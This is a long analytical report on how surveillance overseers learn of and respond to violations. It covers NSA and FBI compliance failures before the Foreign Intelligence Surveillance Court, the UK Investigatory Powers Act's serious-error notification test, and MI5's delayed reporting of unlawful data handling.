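The court approved the new rules in 2011 partly because they banned searching upstream data for Americans. On 24 October 2016 the government told the court orally that NSA analysts had been breaking the ban far more often than it had disclosed. It followed with a written notice on 26 October, the day the court's review of that year's applications was due to end.

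The NSA's inspector general had reviewed searches from the first three months of 2015. The review covered only some of the relevant systems, and only searches for Americans abroad whom the NSA had separate authority to target. Even within these limits it found improper searches, and early results from other reviews suggested that the problem was widespread in every period examined. The government had not mentioned any of these reviews at the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's compliance hearing on 4 October. Judge Rosemary Collyer attributed the omission to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA.

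The NSA had trouble establishing how far the violations reached. In January 2017 it blamed mainly human error, but also the design of some search tools, which included upstream data unless the analyst opted out. Its reviews had left out tools not connected to its system for auditing searches. In mid-March, almost five months after the first disclosure, the agency was still trying to identify every system that held upstream data and every tool that could search it.

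The government eventually chose to change the collection itself. In amendments filed on 30 March 2017, it gave up "about" collection. The NSA could now acquire upstream messages only if they were to or from a target, and could take a bundle only if the target was the active user. The government also promised to destroy upstream data collected on or before 17 March, a process that could take up to a year. Collyer approved the amended program on 26 April, six months after the original deadline. She also allowed analysts to search the newly collected upstream data for Americans, under the same rules as other Section 702 data, because it would no longer contain the most intrusive kinds of bundles.

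Her opinion shows that other parts of the 2011 settlement had failed too. The NSA had never given any analyst the training required to open the separated bundles. Perhaps nobody had opened them as a result, but the court had been relying on a review process that did not exist. An error that lasted from April 2015 to January 2016 may also have left some risky bundles unseparated. The government first said this could have affected about 1.3% of upstream internet collection, and later corrected the figure to 3.7%.

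The opinion also contains an NSA estimate that 85% of certain searches broke the rules between November 2015 and May 2016. In these searches, analysts used one particular tool to look for Americans targeted under separate authority. The figure is not the error rate for all NSA searches, or for searches of upstream data. The NSA could not provide a reliable estimate for the tool's earlier use, which went back to about 2012.

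Outsiders cannot make the calculation for this case that they can make for 2011 because, as Lawfare pointed out, the public version of the opinion blacks out the numbers of analysts, searches and search terms involved. The court also left some questions unanswered. Once the NSA had agreed to destroy the data, the court no longer needed to know how well the agency had repaired the separation of bundles.

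### How much credit self-reporting deserves

On a favorable reading, the duty to report worked in both cases. In 2011 the government itself disclosed how the NSA's devices worked, and within a year the court had an estimate of the violation's scale, new rules were in force and the NSA had decided to delete the old data. In 2016 the NSA's own watchdog and compliance staff found the improper searches, and disclosing them led the government to give up a kind of collection that the court had been willing to approve.

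Critics emphasize how long the disclosure took. Bates's 2012 opinion dates the government's misleading descriptions of upstream collection to 2006, five years before the letter. The engineers who built the devices presumably knew all along that the devices took whole transactions, even if the lawyers who wrote to the court did not. ExposeFacts' *Institutional Lack of Candor*, a compilation from a project that supports whistleblowers, stresses that the court's judges have repeatedly complained about late notices. Collyer did so in 2017, when she rejected the NSA's excuse for taking eleven months to send a preliminary notice. The agency had attributed the delay partly to its work on a remedy, but a preliminary notice isn't supposed to wait for one.

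emptywheel makes a more specific charge, that the NSA's upstream searches were out of control by 2015 at the latest and that the agency nevertheless let them continue for about two more years. The inspector general's findings for early 2015 support the first part. The blog also accuses Collyer of approving the past violations retroactively, which is wrong, because her opinion expressly says that it does not excuse them. But she imposed no penalty for them either. Part of the delay may have occurred inside the government. ODNI's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* explains that it and the Justice Department learned of the additional information only in October 2016. If so, the lawyers who appeared before Collyer on 4 October may not have known what the NSA's own reviewers had found.

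The critics have the better case on timing and on the quality of the first reports. In its May 2011 letter, the government presented the practice as a point needing clarification, though it turned out to be partly unconstitutional. A month later, the government was still reporting that the NSA had found no domestic messages. The court got a realistic estimate because Bates kept asking questions and the government needed his approval to renew the program. But his power to withhold approval was weaker than it looks, because the surveillance continued while he waited for answers, as it did during Collyer's six-month delay.

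The NSA partly decided what even the 2011 sample would measure. It chose to look only for wholly domestic messages, so the court had to guess at the number of Americans' international messages. Bates could point out what was missing, but he had no staff who could open the database and count for themselves. The public could not challenge the method until the opinion was released on 21 August 2013, two months after President Obama had ordered officials to declassify more about the program. The NSA's filings on the sample came out later, after a reporter's request under the Freedom of Information Act in 2016, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *[Redacted caption] Gov't Ex Parte Submissions of Reauthorization Certification and Related Procedures*.

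## Stopping, deleting and punishing after a report

In 2011 Judge Bates could make the NSA rewrite its rules because the agency needed his approval to keep collecting data. This approval, required every year, is still the FISC's main means of enforcing Section 702. When a violation is discovered, the judge can reject the procedures behind it, or approve them and require the government to keep reporting until it has fixed the problem. The agencies delete the data and discipline their own staff.

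### What the judge can order

The judge asks whether each agency's procedures are lawful as written, and then whether they will still be lawful as staff are likely to apply them. Past violations matter mainly to the second question, because the staff's record under the old rules is the best guide to how they will follow new ones.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can reject procedures for their wording alone. Its March 2025 opinion explains why the judge had rejected the proposed rules for drug trafficking a month earlier. FISA treats information about a foreigner as foreign intelligence if it relates to the country's ability to protect itself against the drug trade. Information about an American counts only if it is necessary to that ability, and the proposed rules omitted this stricter test. The court had approved rules with the same omission for other subjects, such as foreign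 governments and terrorist groups. But the drug program could target minor figures in the trade, whose messages would probably contain far more information about Americans that failed the test.

If the procedures pass on both counts, the law requires the judge to approve them. Otherwise the judge must order the government to correct the fault within 30 days or stop the surveillance, and the government chooses which. A judge therefore can't use this power to end a program that the government is willing and able to repair.

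Most violations are too small to make the procedures unlawful, so the judge approves the procedures and adds a reporting requirement. In 2025, for example, the court learned that the FBI had not enforced a training requirement for staff who could see records of employees' computer activity. Those records probably included some raw intercepted information. The judge thought the amount was small and approved the procedures, but ordered the FBI to explain the failure by 1 June 2025 and to report every 90 days until it had completed the training.

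Reporting a problem keeps it before the court but does not stop it. In September 2024 the court told the government to say whether the NSA could suspend one system's searches of Section 702 data, which used identifiers targeted under Executive Order 12333. The government replied that a suspension would "significantly degrade" the agency's intelligence reporting. In its March 2025 opinion, the court did not order a suspension, even though the judge was not satisfied that the searches were lawful. The executive branch's own lawyers can sometimes stop a practice before the court has to decide whether to forbid it. The FBI, for example, turned off its filter for a target's contacts because NSD told it to.

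### Seventy-two million items kept too long

Five years after a Section 702 certification expires, the FBI generally has to delete any raw information collected under it that nobody has reviewed. In November 2020, a software update to one FBI system apparently introduced a coding error that stopped the system from automatically deleting emails and chat records without attachments.

As a result, the FBI kept 72,391,011 items too long. Staff opened 130,514 of them after the deadline, and the FBI passed information from these to others in 193 disseminations. All three figures cover all FISA material in the system, including material from traditional orders against individual targets. The government did not tell the court how many of the opened items were collected under Section 702, although it had earlier reported that those items came from 951 selectors.

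| Step | What the FBI or the court did | What the step could not do |
|---|---|---|
| First purge | By September 2024 the FBI had deleted the items nobody had reviewed | Remove the reviewed items, which the FBI still needed for tracing reports |
| Restricted access | The FBI let only technical staff open the reviewed items | Make agents forget what they had read |
| Recall | The FBI set about recalling disseminations that contained the information | Undo anything recipients had already done with it |
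| Second purge | By 23 December 2024 the FBI had deleted all but 380 of the items | Delete the 380 before the related lawsuits or recalls had ended |
| Updates | The court required a report by 1 May 2025, then one every 90 days until the FBI had finished | Speed up the work, except by making delay visible |

The order of these steps matters. If the FBI had deleted everything as soon as it found the error, it would have lost its best means of identifying the 193 disseminations, and other agencies would still have held copies of information from the messages it had kept too long. Keeping the reviewed items for longer was technically a further breach of the deletion rule, but it was a sensible compromise because the FBI locked agents out of them while technicians traced the copies.

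The cleanup could not undo the intrusion. An agent who read an email overdue for deletion in 2023 may have opened an inquiry because of it, and deleting the email would not close the inquiry. Until the purge, FBI searches could also have retrieved messages that should already have been deleted. The published opinion omits how many of the opened items concerned Americans and whether any investigation relied on them, so nobody outside the government can judge how much harm the error did.

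### Recalling intelligence reports

Recall is the hardest of these steps because the agency that made the mistake does not control the copies. Suppose the FBI sends a report to another department, where an official pastes two paragraphs into a briefing. If the FBI later recalls the report, the department may withdraw it but miss the briefing, which has a different title and is stored in a different system.

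The intelligence agencies have a common policy for such notices, and the court has made ODNI report on how well it works. In February 2025 ODNI said that the agencies knew when they had to issue a notice and what recipients had to do, but were still working out how to reach recipients outside the four agencies that handle raw Section 702 information. ODNI was also investigating systems that don't primarily store intelligence reports but might contain extracts from recalled ones.

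More than 16 years after Congress passed Section 702, the government was still checking that each agency's systems could fully track recalls. The judge ordered a further update by 30 January 2026, including any failures to comply with recalls.

### Disciplining FBI staff

For years the FBI had no set penalties for improper searches. It adopted its FISA Query Accountability Procedures in June 2023, after members of Congress asked what had happened to the employees responsible. Since July 2024 the procedures have also covered supervisors and lawyers who approve an improper search.

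DOJ OIG describes how they work. If the FBI suspects that someone broke the rules intentionally or recklessly, it refers the case to its Inspection Division, which can start disciplinary proceedings. In other cases the bureau's national security lawyers investigate, the employee can explain the search, and a senior official decides whether it was negligent. The penalties for negligence increase with each finding within 24 months:

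1. After one finding, the employee loses access to FISA information until they have repeated all the mandatory training and had individual counseling from an FBI lawyer.
2. After another, they must also sit in on an NSD review, and a lawyer must approve all their searches for between two weeks and a year.
3. After a third, they lose access while a senior official reviews their whole record and decides whether they should ever get it back. The official can also refer them for possible recklessness.

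Official accounts disagree about whether people involved in an incident lose access to raw FISA information while the case is open. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a two-page summary published while Congress was debating renewal, says that everyone involved loses access immediately. DOJ OIG found that suspension was not automatic and that officials sometimes waived it, for instance when the mistake was a typing error. The OIG's account is more convincing because its inspectors interviewed people who run the process.

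The FBI decided more than 800 cases between June 2023 and November 2024 and found negligence in six. Five of these employees had failed to think properly about the legal standard, and some had run the kinds of searches their training had used as examples of what not to do. The sixth had labeled an American's identifier as a foreigner's to see the results without writing a justification, which seems deliberate rather than negligent. All six lost their access and had to retrain, and none had a second finding.

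Only one employee was referred to the Inspection Division, for running searches about members of news organizations without the necessary approval. The question was whether the employee had deliberately avoided asking for approval.

So few findings could mean that the FBI is lenient or that most violations are trivial. There is good evidence that most are trivial. In the year after RISAA, 68 US-person queries failed the legal standard, 37 of them only because of a mistyped search term. Only 18 failed because the user lacked enough facts to justify the search. But the FBI also excused some employees who had searched for people who lacked a close enough link to a foreign power, the kind of mistake that led to the scandals of 2020 and 2021.

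### Whether the penalties change behavior

DOJ OIG thought the procedures had probably improved compliance but could not say by how much. They can't explain most of the improvement, which clearly came before the procedures and their penalties existed. Although the samples differ from year to year, the share of searches reviewed by NSD that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, before the procedures, and then to below 1% in the year after RISAA.

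A little direct evidence suggests that the procedures made staff more careful. When the procedures took effect, one medium-sized field office began requiring a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 search, including searches about foreigners, which the rules did not demand. Staff there told the inspectors they liked having a record to protect them.

The FBI's penalties may have made staff too careful about running searches. Several witnesses had heard colleagues speak of "FISA jail", and some employees waited months for a decision because the FBI had applied the procedures to old searches, which created a backlog. It has since introduced a faster route for people with no more than three typing errors. The evidence of fear is mostly secondhand, since none of the staff who ran searches told the inspectors that they were reluctant to do so themselves. Almost every witness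 wanted a practice system where staff could learn to write searches without risking a violation, but the FBI's main search system is too old to include one.

The evidence barely addresses whether the penalties discourage people from reporting their own mistakes, which is a more important question for the court. In the year after RISAA, NSD's audit found 127 improper US-person queries, while FBI field offices reported only four others themselves. Three of those four were typing errors and one lacked approval. Staff may have kept quiet about the 127, but they may equally have missed errors such as a misspelled name, or assumed that the auditors would find them. There is no earlier figure for comparison.

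Self-reports matter most for the searches that auditors only sample. NSD examined a little over 11,000 searches labeled as foreign after RISAA and found 66 that concerned Americans. An employee who realizes that an unsampled search was mislabeled may be the only person who ever finds out. DOJ OIG's description of the procedures mentions no lighter treatment for people who come forward, so that employee risks a suspension by reporting the mistake and would probably face no penalty otherwise.

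### The British Commissioner's tools

The British Commissioner relies less on formal orders. After an inspection, IPCO sends the authority recommendations, and inspectors return to check whether it has followed them. The recommendations are not legally binding, but an authority that ignores them can expect criticism in the Commissioner's annual report. It will also need judges from the same office to approve its next warrants.

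A Judicial Commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to reconsider the decision, unless the Investigatory Powers Commissioner made it. If an agency has already begun surveillance under an urgent warrant when the Judicial Commissioner refuses approval, the agency must stop as soon as possible, and the Judicial Commissioner can order it to destroy what it collected. In 2019, after MI5, the domestic security service, admitted mishandling data, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner responded with follow-up inspections and closer scrutiny of warrants.

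Most British warrants last six months, so a judge there has frequent chances to refuse and can reject one operation without threatening the rest. A FISC judge gets one main chance a year under Section 702 and has to weigh a violation against the value of the whole program. Refusing should therefore be easier for a British judge, although outright refusals are rare in Britain too. Neither overseer disciplines individual officials. In Britain, their employers do that, or the criminal courts if the officials knowingly or recklessly obtained communications data without authority.

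### The charge that the FISC always renews

Critics argue that the FISC's complaints mean little because it keeps approving the program. After the March 2026 ruling, Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov/FCW that this was a familiar pattern in which agencies find workarounds, compliance breaks down and the public learns about it later. The court has never shut Section 702 down. EPIC, which is suing for the release of the 2026 opinion, points out that the court's order is now the only legal document allowing the surveillance to continue.

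James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the FISC, has rejected the idea that the court is a rubber stamp. In Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*, he noted that its judges write opinions on programs such as Section 702 and that more of these now become public. Opinions alone don't show that a court restrains anyone, and his own rulings offer evidence for both views. In October 2018 he ruled against the FBI's search rules and, according to Lawfare, also faulted applying the bureau's new minimization rules to information from earlier years. But he approved the program again in 2020 while describing widespread violations.

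The number of approvals is a poor measure of the court's effectiveness. The law lets the government correct any fault the court finds, so a strict judge who rejects a package will usually end up approving something, just as a lenient judge would. A better measure is what the government had to change before approval. By that measure, the court's successes include the separation of risky bundles in 2011, the end of "about" collection in 2017 and written reasons for the FBI's searches in 2019.

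The threat of refusal has been better at changing rules than at changing what staff do. The 2019 rules took about 17 months to win approval, and large violations continued after them. The Justice Department and the FBI made two of the most effective later reforms without a specific court order. The department's leaders told the FBI to exclude Section 702 data from searches by default, and the FBI itself decided to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. NSD had found tens of thousands of improper searches in batches from 2019 to 2021. Since September 2023, when the FBI extended the approval rule to every batch, reviewers have found only a few, according to the staff of the federal privacy board, PCLOB. The court's criticism probably helped bring about these reforms, but the FBI was also under other pressure.

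The March 2026 ruling looks like another conditional approval. According to government talking points obtained by Nextgov/FCW, the administration had until 16 April, 30 days after the ruling, to appeal or correct the problems with the agencies' filters. The New York Times reported that the agencies would have to redesign the filters. The government instead planned to appeal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026), and the result is not public. An appeal can weaken the 30-day limit considerably, because the law lets the affected collection continue until the higher court rules.

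Congress could also take away the court's opportunity to refuse approval by letting Section 702 lapse. The Congressional Research Service reports that on 6 June 2026, with the law about to lapse, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Surveillance outside FISA would not need the FISC's yearly approval, so the court could not demand changes to the rules or require a report every 90 days.

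## Judging seriousness and telling the person affected: the UK serious-error test

An agency can delete data it should not have obtained and retrain the official who made the mistake without the person affected ever hearing about it. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must tell that person if the error meets a legal test, but few errors do. More than 2,000 errors came to the attention of the Commissioner's office (IPCO) in 2024, and the Commissioner decided that none met the test.

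### The test in section 231

Section 231 of the Investigatory Powers Act, under the heading *Error reporting*, sets out how the Commissioner must decide:

1. The Commissioner must be aware of a relevant error, which only a public authority can make.
2. Before deciding anything, the Commissioner must ask the authority that made the error for its submissions.
3. The Commissioner decides whether the error is serious. It can't be serious unless it caused significant prejudice or harm to the person concerned.
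4. If it is serious, the Commissioner decides whether the public interest favors telling the person. The seriousness of the error and its effect on the person count on one side. On the other side are any damage to the public interest, national security, the fight against serious crime, the country's economic well-being or the work of the intelligence services.
5. If the answer is yes, the Commissioner must tell the person about the error and about any right to apply to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The letter must include the details the person needs to use that right, but the Commissioner can hold some back to protect the same interests.

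The authority can argue its case on both harm and the public interest, but the person affected can't, because they don't yet know about the error. The Commissioner will also find it hard to ask them how much harm they suffered, since the Act forbids the Commissioner to tell anyone about a relevant error affecting them except under this procedure. The ban also means the Commissioner has no discretion to write to someone out of fairness if an error caused them only moderate harm.

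### Why a breach of rights is not enough

Section 231 also says that a breach of someone's rights under the European Convention on Human Rights does not by itself make an error serious. Those rights, which British courts enforce under the Human Rights Act 1998, include respect for private life, which the state may interfere with only in accordance with the law. An official who obtains a stranger's call records by mistake may well breach the Convention even if nobody reads them. If a breach were enough, a large share of the errors reported to IPCO could count as serious. Parliament instead chose a test that depends on how the error affected the person.

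The test works well for trivial mistakes. Suppose the police mistype a phone number, receive a month of a teacher's call records, notice the mistake and delete them. They have intruded on her privacy, but nothing else in her life has changed. Not telling her is harder to defend if an agency reads her messages for six months before it discovers that it has the wrong woman. Because the surveillance was secret, she may not have lost a job or had a visit from the police. The Act doesn't define harm, so the Commissioner could perhaps treat such a long intrusion as harmful in itself, but the cases IPCO has described as harmful involve more visible consequences. The test therefore makes notification less likely for people who don't know they were watched, although they need it more than a man whose home the police have searched, who already knows that something happened.

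In 2022 and 2023, for example, contractors for the housing ministry were gathering information about companies that had failed to remove unsafe cladding from buildings. According to IPCO, they used intermediaries who gave a false reason for their questions and spoke to 17 people with knowledge of the leasehold industry. None of the 17 knew that the questions came from a government department, and the ministry had no authorization to use covert sources in this way. The ministry never used the information operationally. The Commissioner decided that the errors did not reach the serious-error threshold, and so could not tell the 17 people that the government had deceived them.

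### How IPCO investigates

IPCO assesses each reported error and, if it might be serious, sends an inspector to investigate. The inspector examines the documents, speaks to the people involved and writes a report on the cause, with recommendations if necessary. The Commissioner uses the report to decide whether the error caused harm and whether to tell the person affected, and the authority uses it to prevent a repeat.

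The criteria for opening an investigation are broader than the legal test. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* lists three kinds of case:

- technical faults in telecommunications companies' disclosure systems that cause a significant number of wrong disclosures
- action against someone because of an error, such as telling another authority that they are a suspect, visiting them, searching their home or arresting them
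- wrongful disclosure of a large volume of communications data or of a particularly sensitive set

By 2024 the list no longer included companies' technical faults, but it did include cases in which an authority obtained communications data without authorization. It mentioned arrests and home searches but not visits, though IPCO still investigated several mistaken visits that year.

Many of the worst cases begin with an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Providers often give the same address to different customers at different times, so the police need the right number, date, time and time zone. If a request gives the wrong time zone, the provider may name whoever had the address an hour earlier. In 2019, 506 of the 1,011 reportable communications-data errors involved a wrong identifier or a wrong time or date, the mistakes that IPCO considered most likely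 to become serious.

Investigations into child abuse images often depend on IP addresses, and a mistake can be devastating. *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers* (2019), from the Bingham Centre, a rule-of-law research institute, quotes the Commissioner's first annual report. The report warns that social services may take a wrongly suspected person's children into care, an employer may suspend or dismiss them, and bail conditions may force them to leave home.

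The Home Office and its partners developed an Error Reduction Strategy to prevent such mistakes, which calls for a colleague to check the work at several points. The strategy probably helps the people it protects more than notification does, because it can stop the police from going to the wrong home.

### A wrong address in a grooming inquiry

One investigation in the annex to IPCO's 2024 report began with several IP addresses linked to child grooming offenses. For technical reasons, the public authority received one of them with its ending cut off. An incomplete address can point to the wrong customer. For example, an address ending in 254 becomes one ending in 25 if the last digit is missing, and that address may belong to another household. The telecommunications company had mentioned the problem in a declaration attached to the data, but staff evidently overlooked the warning or did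 not understand it.

Police officers went to the home the data pointed to and questioned the residents. They found no link to the main suspect and began to think there had been a mistake, which a review traced to the shortened address. IPCO classed it as a human error by the public authority. The classification mattered because the Commissioner could not have applied section 231 to a mistake by the company.

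The Commissioner then decided that the visit had not caused the occupants significant prejudice or harm. IPCO therefore had no need to consider the public interest and could not write to them. Instead, it had the problem brought to the attention of the relevant staff. Unless the police chose to explain, the occupants would not have learned about the shortened address or the inspector's inquiry. The finding on harm is debatable, and the annex gives no reasons for it. Many people would be badly shaken if officers came to their home to ask about child grooming, especially if their neighbors or children were watching.

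In 2019 IPCO judged that significant harm was clear in four cases, three about indecent images and one about a crime still in progress. In all four, the police had needed to find out which customer was using an IP address at a particular time. In two of them, the Commissioner wrote to the people affected and told them of their right to apply to the tribunal.

IPCO did not explain why it sent no letter in the other two, but telecommunications companies may have made the mistakes. The same report describes three investigations that fell outside the legal definition for that reason, two of which had caused significant harm. IPCO told none of the people affected, but thought they might be told as a result of data protection law. Whether an officer or a phone company mistyped a number makes little difference to someone the police wrongly suspect, but it can determine whether the Commissioner writes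 to them. Companies were responsible for 360 of the 1,730 reportable communications-data errors in 2024. IPCO sends summaries of such errors to the Information Commissioner, who can take enforcement action.

### What the published counts mean

Each annual report must state how many relevant errors the Commissioner learned of, how many were serious and how many people the Commissioner informed. The figures are hard to compare because IPCO has used "serious" sometimes for errors that met the criteria for an investigation and sometimes for errors that met the legal test of harm.

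| Year | Reportable communications-data errors | Errors IPCO called serious | What "serious" meant | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 926 | 24, from 33 investigations | The error met IPCO's criteria for investigation | Eight people |
| 2018 | 903 | 8 | The error caused significant prejudice or harm | The people affected in all eight cases |
| 2019 | 1,011 | 14, from 18 investigations | Unclear, since harm was clear in only four | The people affected in two cases |
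| 2024 | 1,730 | None, from nine investigations | The error caused significant prejudice or harm | Nobody |

In 2017 IPCO described all 33 errors it investigated as "considered to be serious", but later found that nine did not meet its own criteria. In 2018 it used the legal definition to determine that eight errors were serious. In its 2019 report, IPCO again claims to use the legal definition for its 14 serious errors, but describes significant harm as "clearly apparent" in only four. IPCO compares these four with the eight from 2018, so the number with clear harm halved even though the headline figure for serious errors rose from eight to 14.

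Jacques (2022), in *Report published on use of covert powers*, reports 29 investigations and four cases of significant harm for 2020. The number of investigations had risen by more than half since 2019, while the number of harmful cases stayed the same.

Chapter 5 of the 2024 report says that IPCO investigated nine potentially serious errors and found that none had caused enough harm to meet the definition of a serious error. The report can seem to contradict itself because its summary says that no error met the definition, but the annex describing the nine cases is titled "Serious errors".

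The chapter's description of the nine is less reliable. It says they involved police officers who went to the wrong address while trying to help people in crisis, but only three of the cases in the annex do. In one of these, an officer used a phone number from a different investigation and sent colleagues to a stranger's home to look for a missing person. A fourth case was the mistaken visit about child grooming. Two more involved wrong phone numbers but no reported visit to a wrong address, and in the other three, officials sought data without proper authority.

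That year, the intelligence agencies reported 333 errors that fell short of the test, up from 222 in 2023. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets, large collections of information mostly about people of no intelligence interest, rose from 43 to 113. Most were typing mistakes found when MI5 began auditing its staff's written reasons more thoroughly, so the increase reflects better detection more than worse behavior. The National Crime Agency's rise from 18 interception errors to 47 is more worrying. Some were old mistakes uncovered by its own inquiries, but IPCO also blamed poor training and staff who did not follow guidance, and the rate showed no sign of falling by the end of the year.

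IPCO published its report for 2025 on 29 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026), four errors met the definition of a serious error in 2025, when authorities obtained 346,998 authorizations for communications data. A rise from none to four is too small to establish a trend.

*The other side of communications data* (Smith, 2014), a legal blog post last updated in November 2026, gives a longer series. Smith counts 89 occasions since 2008 on which mistakes with communications data led to an arrest, a wrong accusation, a search under warrant or something equally serious. There were 21 in 2017, nine in 2018 and four in each of the next two years. Smith suggests that the Error Reduction Strategy may have helped. The strategy can't easily explain the whole fall because it came out only in November 2018, although some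 forces may have adopted its checks earlier. By Smith's count, 2025 was worse than the previous four years.

The 2025 report also described harm that may not count as error. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) recounts that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, wrongly linked innocent people to terrorism because an unusual internet application made its method of finding suspects unreliable. On five occasions, officers stopped people at ports or airports, detained them, copied their devices and took their biometrics. IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and that intelligence is sometimes wrong. A relevant error requires a failure to comply with a rule, so if GCHQ followed the rules, section 231 does not require the Commissioner to tell those travelers why officers stopped them.

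### The case for and against the harm threshold

The Bingham Centre objected to section 231 while Parliament was still considering the bill. It accepted that secrecy would sometimes be necessary, even where a person had suffered significant harm, but thought it wrong for the law to presume against notification. It also objected that nobody has to reconsider a refusal. A refusal made to protect an investigation may no longer be justified a few years later, but the Act sets no date for a review. The Centre proposed a review every five years, but Parliament did not adopt this. The Centre thought the Act might allow later notification, but doubted that the Commissioner should start the practice without a decision from Parliament.

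The centre's complaint about the figures has proved right. It could not tell from the 2017 report how many errors had caused significant harm, or how many letters the Commissioner had withheld in the public interest. It calculated that the police had arrested or searched 19 people, while IPCO had notified eight and was still investigating errors that affected another ten. That apparently left one person without a letter. But two entries in the annex had identical wording, so IPCO may have counted one case twice. If so, everyone arrested or searched had perhaps received a letter or might still receive one.

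A person who suspects an error can't get an answer by asking IPCO. In November 2023 a man named Horsfall asked whether anyone had reported errors in the disclosure to Merseyside Police of his calls with his lawyers. IPCO would neither confirm nor deny that anyone had. In 2024 a court twice refused him permission to challenge that reply, and the Information Commissioner found that IPCO had met its data protection duties. He could still have complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner for help, but section 231 gives nobody a right to demand the information directly.

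There are good practical reasons for some kind of threshold. Most communications-data errors come from swapping a digit or letter, and staff usually catch them before they harm anyone. IPCO would need a name and address to write to the owner of a mistyped phone number, so somebody might have to obtain more of that person's private information. The letter could cause alarm over data that no one had read. Sending one for each of more than 1,700 errors a year would also take staff away from inspections when IPCO's budget has been cut by about 4%. Authorities, which report most errors themselves, might become less open if every report led to a letter and a possible claim.

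These reasons don't justify the threshold in every case. Secrecy is a weak argument for it, because the public-interest balance already allows the Commissioner to withhold a letter that would expose an investigation. Concerns about cost and needless alarm apply to a mistyped number corrected within the hour, but much less to months of reading the wrong person's messages. Parliament could meet most of these concerns by letting the Commissioner treat a long or deep intrusion as serious without proof of further harm, which would still leave the great majority of errors below the threshold.

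### Notification in the United States

American law has no equivalent of section 231 for compliance incidents. Reports of improper FBI searches go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Congress, and nobody has to consider telling the person whose messages an agent read. FISA requires notice to defendants in some prosecutions. A judge may have to notify an American if the government starts emergency surveillance and then fails to get approval, although the judge can postpone or drop the notice. An improper search of messages the FBI already holds doesn't trigger either rule.

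By contrast, when the FBI searched for the names of donors to a congressional campaign, a donor who read about it in the news could not check whether their name was on the list, and no tribunal would look into it without proof.

British law would probably not have helped most of those donors either, because the Commissioner would be unlikely to find significant harm if an agency searched for their messages and took no further action. The British duty makes a difference mainly when a mistake leads to an arrest, a search or some other visible consequence.

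Notification also depends on the records an agency keeps. Even if Congress copied section 231, the FBI could not notify most of the people whose messages its staff picked out with the old filter, because it did not log the filter's use.

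## Finding out what an agency has not reported

The British Commissioner can investigate an error, or write to the person it harmed, only after learning of it. MI5 knew from May 2016 of a very high risk that it was holding intercepted data unlawfully, but the Commissioner did not hear of it until 21 February 2019. This kind of silence is hard to notice because an agency hiding a violation looks the same from outside as one with nothing to report.

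### MI5's "ungoverned spaces"

The fullest public account is the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), a judgment on a claim by two campaign groups. It concerns a computer system, which the judges call only the "technology environment", where MI5 stored and analyzed data obtained under warrants. The law required MI5 to destroy every copy of intercepted material once it had no authorized reason to keep it. MI5 had not set up reviews and deletion across the whole system, and it did not fully know what data was there; one internal paper likened much of it to the "wild west".

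Inspectors had found signs of the problem years earlier. In August 2013, after the Snowden leaks, the Interception Commissioner, who headed one of IPCO's predecessors, asked the agencies how they stored and deleted intercepted material. Inspectors found that November that MI5 was keeping some of it too long, but the Commissioner thought it impractical to demand major changes while MI5 was reforming its own systems. On 18 November 2014, MI5 officials noted in an internal minute that the agency was keeping a vast amount of data it did not need. The Commissioner inspected MI5 eight days later and concluded that its compliance was good.

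Over the next four years, what MI5 told outsiders fell further and further behind what its own staff were writing.

| Date | What MI5 knew | What MI5 told outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | A compliance team found that data might be in "ungoverned spaces", against MI5's policies | Nothing |
| December 2016 to March 2017 | Officials accepted in a March paper that MI5 could not assure outsiders that it was handling information lawfully | It told the Home Office of a "red" risk that it was breaking the law on handling information, but gave no details |
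| April to July 2018 | Staff listed a series of high risks and could not report confidently on legal compliance | It told the Home Office that it would be ready to comply fully with the 2016 Act |
| October 2018 | Board members heard that systems were not handling data lawfully and that the Commissioner might refuse warrants | It told the Home Office that the risk had fallen to "amber", so it no longer needed to brief the Commissioner |
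| December 2018 | The information policy director advised reporting as soon as possible | Nothing |
| January 2019 | A board committee decided on 24 January to report | A week later, the deputy director general wrote to the Commissioner that introducing the 2016 Act had "gone well so far" |

MI5 briefed the then Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, on 27 February 2019, six days after giving notice. It said its board had not properly understood the problem until late 2018, but Fulford thought the board had a clear view of it by January 2018. The tribunal found no evidence that anyone had tried to hide information, but called the delay "a serious misjudgement". MI5 conceded that it should have notified the Commissioner in 2016.

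The director who recommended reporting argued that MI5 had a duty to do so, and that it would probably face public censure and calls to curb its powers if the Commissioner or the tribunal discovered that it had not reported. MI5 had been under that duty for years without reporting, so the fear of discovery may have been the deciding reason.

IPCO moved quickly once it knew, and its inspectors examined the system itself from 18 to 22 March 2019. On 5 April, Fulford ruled that MI5 had undoubtedly held and handled the data unlawfully. He warned that Judicial Commissioners would probably refuse new warrants unless MI5 could show that it would handle the resulting data lawfully. By October, after three more inspections, IPCO was satisfied with the new arrangements, although MI5 had only begun to delete the old data.

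Ministers had signed warrants throughout this period. A minister may approve a warrant only if satisfied that MI5 will protect what it collects and delete it in time, and the Home Secretary did not learn until late March 2019 that MI5 had failed to do this. Judicial Commissioners, who began approving warrants in 2018, had the same incomplete information, so the double lock gave no extra protection against this failure. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal held that ministers had issued unlawful warrants from late 2014 until 5 April 2019. The government had conceded only a period that began more than a year later. The public judgment does not give the number of unlawful warrants.

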